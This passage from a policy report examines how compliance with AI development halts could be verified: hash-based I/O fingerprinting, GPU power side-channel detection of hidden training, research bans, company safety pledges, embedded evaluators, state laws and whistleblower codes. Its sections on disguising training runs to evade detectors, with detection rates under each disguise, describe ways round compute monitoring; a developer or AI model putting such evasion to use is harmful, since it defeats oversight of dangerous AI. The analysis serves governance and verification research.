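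Random checks could meet that standard if the verifier had a complete record to sample from. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would create one by converting all the data entering and leaving a data centre into hashes, short codes from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data. If an operator later submitted false records, their hashes would not match. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would expose at least one about 96% of the time, however many records there were. The device would make it difficult to get the results of a hidden job out of the building, but would not prevent the job itself. Nobody has built it yet. Its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

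Power sensors are further along, because researchers have tried them on real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of its activity. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised the training in four ways, and the software still detected at least 99% of it under three of the disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the fourth disguise cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but that a second test raised it to at least 98%.

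Kimpson instead recorded the current that a chip drew during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so he did not have to anticipate each disguise. His monitor detected all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on good recordings. When he left out one type of permitted work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while that work ran, which at least made the problem obvious. When the recordings included forbidden work, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign that it was failing.

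These results are promising, but they come from single chips, and Kimpson used only a small model. He also did not test an operator who kept adapting to the detector. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

### Which parts exist

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, arrange the available methods into six layers. They think each layer, if states developed it fully, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which is a narrower scope than the draft treaty's.

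| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a log of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Readings show how much work the chips did, and a trusted data centre reruns samples | Nobody has built the trusted data centres |
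| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers reveal a hidden project | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

States could set up the layers that rely on people fairly quickly. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, came to a similar view after rating 20 hardware mechanisms. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records and rough measurements of power, but the mechanisms that a treaty would need most were the least mature. Tamper-resistant meters inside chips, for instance,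 might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

Scher and Thiergart think that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. If inspectors still cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Checking idle chips reveals few secrets, but the owner loses the income from using them. This also doesn't help with chips that inspectors have never found, so insiders and intelligence agencies would still have to do most of the searching for hidden sites.

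### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research because they think limits on training would not last otherwise. They cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Their treaty would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, techniques for training models across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. An international body would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under supervision, and could move the boundary as the science changed.

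Each state would have to outlaw the banned research and set penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few people can advance the most capable models. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A broader group would be harder to monitor, since about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge.

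Scher later listed 28 ways to gain confidence that research had stopped, including search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects, and automated review of computer code to work best at declared organisations. He also suggests looking for the results of secret research. A group that had discovered a better method would want a large cluster to use it on, so inspectors could review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and investigate any unfamiliar method. This check would fail if the group had a large enough cluster of its own.

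Making the research illegal would itself discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is probably least reliable for a secret government programme, whose staff would have little to fear from their own police.

These plans also depend on humans doing the research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI systems were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026 Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. A state could then continue the research in secret with hidden chips and a copy of a capable model, and interviews with human experts would reveal much less. Letting states keep running existing models would also become riskier, because inspectors would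 have to check what people were using them for.

A halt would severely restrict scientific freedom. Governments could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, or allow anyone within their borders to carry it out. The options Scher and colleagues describe include official review of research plans and papers, monitoring software on work computers, and secure offices where personal devices are banned. As a precedent, they point to the American rule that information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. They acknowledge that the rule's constitutionality is unresolved, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

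Scientists might also struggle to know what the law forbade. For example, a cheaper way of training a medical model could turn out to help with general-purpose models. Scher accepts that the effects of research are hard to predict, which was one of McGinnis's objections to Joy's oath. An authority worried about missing something dangerous would have reason to ban too much. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression.

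Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, could leak secrets and carries some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept this because they think the alternative is a race that could kill everyone. People who consider that outcome very unlikely have much less reason to accept the drawbacks.

### When compute stops being a good measure

Limits on compute are based on the assumption that more computing power means more danger, but that relationship changes as methods improve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that any trained expert could check, but no equivalent test can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm.

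Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the requirement falls threefold each year, developers will need fewer than 10,000 chips, about the limit of reliable satellite detection, in just over two years, and only 16 in about eight years. If it falls sixtyfold, they will reach those numbers in about seven months and just over two years.

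Developers may also learn to spread a training run across many small sites. And they can make an existing model more capable without a new training run by letting it work longer on each problem. Daley defends limits on training compute as a near-term measure but not a permanent one.

An agreement could also weaken as chips become more numerous and powerful. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which each country compares the benefits of cooperation with the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating. As compute grows, a secret project can catch up with the most advanced paused models sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures follow from the example's assumptions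 and are not forecasts.

Supporters of a halt answer that governments can slow both trends. The draft treaty would restrict the research that makes compute limits obsolete, allow a cap on chip production, and let its governing body lower the limits later. But the chip count, which is the easiest part of the treaty to check, would then depend on the research ban, which is the hardest.

### Better monitoring and better spying

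Daley argues that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a modest deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Even the limited records needed for this could be revealing. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing base was. With AI, analysts could combine such records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. They could also store the records and analyse them years later with better systems.

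Daley thinks this transparency-security trade-off can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts what it discloses, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the fear of spying worse.

One answer is to design equipment that reveals only whether a state is complying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible under that condition. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would send the verifier only hashes, and the operator could monitor the same signal to confirm this. Daley wants such equipment and notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he doubts that anyone has shown it could work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

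Barnett argues that governments might accept intrusive inspections if they feared a catastrophe enough, just as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He concedes that leaders are unlikely to do so today.

Daley's argument is plausible, but it rests on the history of other weapons, since no state has yet tried to monitor another's AI chips under a treaty. He does not claim that the cycle makes agreement impossible. He recommends that the two countries' specialists begin testing equipment together before negotiators commit, as seismologists did for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, though he adds that AI specialists would have to work much faster. Checks would also have to run during training, because someone might copy the model before a violation was discovered.

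### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to a verified halt. When an interviewer asked the American vice-president, JD Vance, in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in Cankaya and colleagues). Verification could reduce that kind of doubt, but it would not remove the attraction of winning the race.

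Some existing rules refer to compute but don't require independent verification of it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American order required developers to report large training runs until the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari found that the European and American rules both relied on companies' own figures, and that Britain's testing of new models was voluntary.

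On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

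- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

None of these aims would ban a training run or a line of research. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The independent checks come closest to verification. They would require access to known developers, but no state would have to prove that it had no secret programme.

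## Can outsiders check a company's promise to stop?

Companies build the most capable AI models, and some have promised to hold back from particular work, although no treaty requires it. A company can abandon such a promise more easily than a state can leave a treaty. A state must give three months' notice before withdrawing from the Biological Weapons Convention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company, which makes the Claude AI models, to change its safety rules with its board's approval after consulting a separate group of trustees. The company has to publish the new text only by the day it takes effect.

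Trade secrecy also shields a company's research. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to remove technical details of its models and training methods from the safety reports it publishes. But a government can demand a company's documents, question its staff under oath and punish it for lying, which nobody could do to the Soviet Union.

### Google's promise about weapons

In June 2018 Google's staff were protesting against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded by listing AI applications that Google would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, they included weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone to do so. The list also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for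 weapons* (2018) reported that Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the wording from the start. Like the ban in the BWC, the weapons clause depended on what the work was for. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage can also help manage traffic, and Google itself would decide what a contract's "principal purpose" was.

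On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. It now promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025). James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the principles dated from 2018 and needed updating. They also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security (Fortune, 2025). The American privacy group EPIC accused Google of breaking its promise and replacing it with vague language (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025).

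Google explained the new principles in a blog post, but reporters drew attention to the missing list. Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch, quoted in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*, credited Bloomberg with noticing the change first. The list was still on Google's website a week earlier.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). This suggests the pressure came more from conditions across the industry than from anything particular to Google.

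### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was closer to relinquishment, because it covered developing models as well as using them. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, set out levels of safeguards for increasingly capable models. *Responsible Capability Scaling* described Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic adopted the policy "unilaterally", so it applied whatever competitors did. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

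On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what other companies do from the more demanding ones it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the more demanding measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, which weakened its case that others should act. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic added that if one developer paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME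 that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The February policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a similarly capable model can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety matches theirs. Both promises depend on what rivals are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Its restraint now depends partly on restraint by other companies that it can't verify, which is the same problem states face under a treaty.

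Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that AI companies' safety promises were worthless. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself after warning that such AI could escape human control. They also wrote that the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and was "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included the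 computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its policy in February, but not that it did so quietly, because it published the new policy with an essay explaining it. The company had also said in 2023 that the policy would evolve. But it dropped the unconditional promise before reaching the levels where keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice, so outsiders could not have relied on it.

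On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise, but the public knows about it only because Amodei announced it.

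### What a secret breach would look like

Google and Anthropic both changed their policies in public, so anyone could see that a promise had ended. Outsiders would have had more trouble noticing if either company had broken its promise without changing its policy.

Suppose Google had kept its list while secretly supplying software for choosing targets. It would have needed a customer, a contract and engineers to install the software. Any of these might have exposed the work, although military secrecy would have made that less likely.

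A breach of Anthropic's old promise could have left fewer traces. If tests had shown that a model had crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, and managers had let training continue, the data centre would have looked the same from outside. The company might have released the model months later with a safety report, and readers would have had no way to tell when its staff first saw the results.

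The managers might not have needed to lie. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A dishonest company could therefore announce the same conclusion as an honest one from the same tests.

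In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its policy in small ways during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The disclosure counts in the company's favour, but outsiders would have struggled to discover the lapses without it.

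Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released, but it covers a model used only internally only if Anthropic decides that the model poses significant additional risks. Outside experts may be able to check whether the report is correct, but they cannot tell from it whether it is complete.

### Evaluators inside the company

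In September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He called this the "key step for verifiability" of any commitment to slow down (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six of its staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

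METR will publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show evaluators the details and let the public see their conclusions.

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's own staff may use a dangerous model long before then. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. The reasoning also applies to a pause in training, because someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether training stopped for six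 weeks.

Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, is not independent and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of secure authority is the most serious problem for verification, because Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave, whereas the UN Security Council had obliged Iraq to admit inspectors. A company planning to break its promise could end the evaluators' access first, although that would arouse suspicion.

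OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### What the law adds

Three American states now require some of these once-voluntary practices by law. The laws in California and New York built on company policies like Anthropic's, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

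California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

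These laws can provide some evidence about research that a company says it is not doing, though none of them orders a company to stop a line of research.

| Legal duty | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | What the company has promised, if the promise is in the framework | Whether the company is keeping the promise |
| Report incidents | That something went wrong, perhaps in work the company had not disclosed | Forbidden work that goes smoothly |
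| Undergo an annual audit | Whether the records the auditor sees match the framework | Work that the company kept out of those records |

Under the California law, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore retreat from a promise openly, as Google and Anthropic did, but it would break the law if it secretly ignored a promise still in the framework. Companies also have some choice over which promises to include. Anthropic, for example, calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework.

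Of the three duties, audits could reveal the most, but their value will depend on what the auditors can see. Comparing a company's list of projects with its electricity bills and cloud computing payments would make a large training run harder to hide, though small experiments could still go unnoticed.

If officials suspect a violation, they can go further than an auditor by demanding emails and questioning staff. But they need a reason to investigate, and that reason may have to come from an employee. California's law protects employees who report certain dangers.

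### Companies that sell DNA

Outsiders have had more success testing a promise made by companies that make DNA. A laboratory sends such a company a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA. Because someone could use this service to get part of a dangerous pathogen, many companies promise to screen orders. They compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a common screening procedure.

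The companies mostly check themselves. At the start of 2026 no federal law in the United States required them to screen, and the government's 2010 guidance was voluntary. In 2024 the White House drew up a rule that recipients of federal research money should buy only from companies that declared they screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary too. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member governments must approve it before it becomes law.

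Independent tests have found serious gaps in DNA screening. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus that screening should have flagged. Some of the 36 may have noticed a worrying order but decided that the customer was legitimate. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some potentially harmful proteins designed with AI. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The study did not test how companies handle real orders.

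Authorised testers can measure how well a company keeps a promise to refuse certain orders by placing such orders themselves. If the company wrongly accepted 10% of them, 20 independent test orders would reveal at least one failure about 88% of the time. Testers cannot check a promise not to do research this way, because there is nothing to order. An outsider would have to search the company for work that may not exist, or hear about it from someone inside.

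## How could a code of conduct help with verification?

Under Joy's code, scientists would refuse forbidden work and report it. Each duty could help with verification, but the two partly conflict, because a scientist who refuses to join never sees anything to report. The most likely informants are therefore people who joined despite the code, or who learned the real purpose of their work only after they had started.

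### Bethe and Rotblat

Joy took both ideas from physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb. Hans Bethe had directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, he wrote a letter asking scientists in all countries to stop developing and making further nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. He wasn't sure governments would ever agree to stop, but he thought individual scientists could influence them "by withholding their skills".

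The letter was unusual even among scientists who campaigned for disarmament. The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) reports that the federation's president released it that July in Hiroshima, at one of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. Other veterans of the wartime project, including Glenn Seaborg and Robert Wilson, endorsed it. The federation had never before asked scientists to stop working on weapons, and the Pugwash movement had considered such an appeal but never made one. Observers at the conference said scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments than of colleagues, because an appeal to colleagues implies censure of those who disagree.

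Joy wrote that his code would answer Bethe's call, but Bethe had asked scientists only to refuse weapons work. The duty to report came from Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who led Pugwash and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) read out Bethe's statement and said that the arms race would be over if all scientists heeded it. He added that governments and companies sometimes conceal the purpose of research, and that scientists should have a duty to expose this, even if they suffered heavily for it. He suggested ethical guidelines, perhaps as a voluntary Hippocratic oath, which he thought would be most valuable to young scientists starting their careers.

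Rotblat himself had refused to keep working on the bomb. He left Los Alamos in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not get one, and he was the only scientist there to leave for that reason. The others finished the work. At the authorities' request, he had told colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so they did not learn that he had refused.

### Ideals, advice and penalties

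The sociologist Brian Rappert divides professional codes into three types. Rappert (2004), in *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, calls them aspirational, advisory and enforceable.

- **Aspirational codes** state ideals. The American student branch of Pugwash wrote a pledge of this type, which the biologist Lewis Wolpert quotes. Those who take it promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".
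- **Advisory codes** help people decide what to do. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, for example, has a board that answers members' ethical questions and publishes its opinions.
- **Enforceable codes** belong to a system of professional or legal regulation that can punish people for breaking them.

In *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct*, Rappert and Dando call the three types codes of ethics, codes of conduct and codes of practice, but few organisations use the names so consistently.

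Rappert thinks an aspirational code may draw attention to a danger but will almost certainly fail to dissuade anyone determined to break it. An advisory code could do more for verification. Diplomats wrote the BWC for governments, and it gives no guidance to laboratory scientists, who may never have heard of it. An advisory code could explain what the ban means for their own work and when they should be suspicious of someone else's.

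That guidance is only useful if the code is specific. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on secret American projects that included testing a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and checking whether someone could build a biological weapons plant from commercially available materials. Officials called this defensive research, but critics thought it might violate the BWC. Australian microbiologists had a code against knowingly doing research for the production or promotion of biological warfare agents. Rappert points out that both sides could have quoted such a code in their favour. An employee who consulted it would still not have known whether she had anything to report.

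Both Joy and Rotblat took the Hippocratic oath as their model, presumably because doctors seem to obey professional rules. But in Britain, at least, those rules do not get their force from the oath. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, judges them by its own published standards, and does not require the oath or record who has taken it. According to *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*, 85% of the public believe that their own doctors have taken the oath, although only 70% of medical schools use it.

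The General Medical Council can punish doctors because they must by law be on its register to practise medicine in Britain. Its *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors* reports that tribunals struck off 48 of 410,566 doctors in 2025, or about one in 8,600, and suspended another 68. The council assessed 13,465 complaints and closed about nine in ten at the first stage. The process began with these complaints, whereas a secret laboratory would have no patients to make them.

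Most sciences have nothing like the medical register, so a microbiologist expelled from a learned society can keep working in her laboratory. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, found that American engineering societies generally did not enforce their codes, and that most engineers had no licence to lose. An engineer who broke a code risked little more than the disapproval of people who knew about it. A writer in Chemistry World considers licensing chemists so that their societies could enforce their codes, and suspects that many chemists do not know these codes exist.

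Licensing would help enforce a scientific code against companies and individuals. It would do much less against a government programme, because the licensing body depends on the same government. Even after South Africa's government changed, the country's medical regulator struggled to discipline Wouter Basson, the cardiologist who had run its secret chemical and biological weapons programme. The regulator found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013, about two decades after the programme closed, but a court set the proceedings aside in 2019 because members of the panel appeared biased.

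### Refusing because others will refuse

A code may work without penalties if it changes what people expect of each other. The philosopher Michael Davis argued this in a 1991 essay, *Thinking Like an Engineer*, and also in a teaching guide with Heinz Luegenbiehl. Their example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, unanimously advised against it because the seals might fail in the cold. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed until his boss asked him to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Lund then approved the launch, and seven astronauts died.

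Luegenbiehl and Davis ask the reader to imagine engineering without a shared rule that public safety comes first. An engineer could still refuse dangerous work for reasons of conscience, but her employer would see her scruples as a personal flaw and replace her with someone who had none. Replacing her would achieve nothing if every competent engineer would also refuse.

In an example with invented numbers, a company asks two engineers to work on a forbidden project and needs only one of them. Each engineer values keeping her job at 2 points and stopping the project at another 2. If both refuse, the company drops the project and keeps them both. If only one refuses, it fires her. The table gives the first engineer's score.

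| | Her colleague refuses | Her colleague agrees |
|---|---|---|
| **She refuses** | 4 (keeps her job, project stops) | 0 (loses her job, project continues) |
| **She agrees** | 2 (keeps her job, project continues) | 2 (keeps her job, project continues) |

If *p* is the chance that her colleague refuses, refusing is worth 4*p* on average and agreeing is worth 2, so she does better by refusing if *p* is above one half. A code that both engineers know and respect can raise *p* above that level without changing anyone's values. Rotblat's silence about his reasons mattered because a refusal that nobody hears about does not change what colleagues expect.

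Luegenbiehl and Davis think that an engineer's duties do not depend on a promise. This answers one of McGinnis's objections to Joy's oath, that many scientists would refuse to swear it. In their view, an engineer benefits when other engineers put safety first, so it is fair to expect the same of her. But they accept that a code is a "dead letter" if the profession does not generally follow it. They treat the Thiokol engineers' advice as evidence that engineers did generally follow theirs, though Lund's change of mind is evidence that a manager could overcome the code's influence in one evening.

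The argument breaks down if the company gives a promotion worth 3 points to anyone who agrees when her colleague refuses. Agreeing then brings her 5 points instead of the 2 in the table, which is more than the 4 she would get by refusing, so trusting her colleague to refuse no longer gives her a reason to do the same. Only a penalty, such as losing a licence, could make refusing the better choice again. The argument also weakens when more colleagues could replace her. If any of ten could, each must be at least 93% likely to refuse before she does better by refusing, because the chance that all ten refuse is then about one half (0.93^10).

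For the technologies that worried Joy, the odds could be much worse. Suppose 1,000 scientists could each make a dangerous agent alone, and a very successful code reduces each one's chance of doing so to 0.1%. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Refusal works far better against a project that needs a team. If the project needs five of those 1,000 scientists, the chance that five or more ignore the code is about 0.4%. But that calculation assumes the scientists decide independently, and a government can recruit, pay and threaten people until it has enough. The Soviet Union staffed dozens of biological weapons institutes after signing the BWC. A code might slow such a programme by driving away its best candidates, but verifiers would still need to find the programme.

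### What a tip is worth

Codes have not always encouraged people to report. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members that they should consider protecting a client's or employer's interests their first professional obligation. By the late 1980s the National Society of Professional Engineers required engineers to notify "the appropriate authority" if their employer overruled them in a way that endangered the public. Luegenbiehl and Davis note that this authority could be someone outside the company.

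Such a report could be very valuable to inspectors. In the earlier example, one of 400 laboratories hid a forbidden programme. Inspectors recognised the programme in half their visits to that laboratory and raised false alarms in 2% of visits to the others, so only about 6% of alarms were true. Now suppose a tip raises the probability that a particular laboratory is guilty from one in 400 to one in four.

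- The chance that the laboratory is guilty and the inspectors recognise the programme is 25% × 50%, or 12.5%.
- The chance that it is innocent and they raise a false alarm is 75% × 2%, or 1.5%.
- The share of alarms that are true is 12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 1.5), or about 89%.

The inspectors' equipment is no better than before, but an alarm is now more likely to indicate a real violation. If they find nothing, the probability of guilt falls only from 25% to about 15%, so the tip helps confirm a violation much more than a clean visit helps rule one out.

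A tip deserves this much weight only if false tips are fairly rare. Suppose staff at the guilty laboratory have a 50% chance of reporting it in a given year, while the other 399 laboratories together produce 1.5 mistaken or malicious reports. One report in four would be true. Inspectors who followed up every report would make about two visits a year and have a 25% chance of finding the programme, compared with 5% from 40 random visits. If the number of false reports doubled, only one in seven reports would be true, but an alarm after a tip would still be true about 81% of the time.

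These sums depend on someone checking the tip before acting on it. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" told German officials that his country had built mobile germ laboratories. In February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, used the defector's story at the UN to argue that Iraq was hiding weapons. UN inspectors visited a site the defector had described that month and found nothing to support his story. The invasion went ahead, and he later admitted making it up.

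### Vanunu and Mirzayanov

Scientists such as Pasechnik and Alibek revealed the Soviet biological programme after reaching the West. Mordechai Vanunu and Vil Mirzayanov went to the press, and both suffered for it.

Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona for about nine years. He secretly took about 60 photographs there, and in October 1986 the Sunday Times of London published his account of an underground plant for separating plutonium. Experts who examined his evidence concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. American officials had visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s and failed to find the plant.

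Vanunu's disclosure came late, since Israel had probably built its first nuclear weapons by 1967. It also led to no inspection. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had not exposed a broken commitment, and no international body had the right to investigate his claims. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

Before the article appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. He served the full term, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 the authorities restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners. In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat used Vanunu as his example of how much a whistleblower might suffer.

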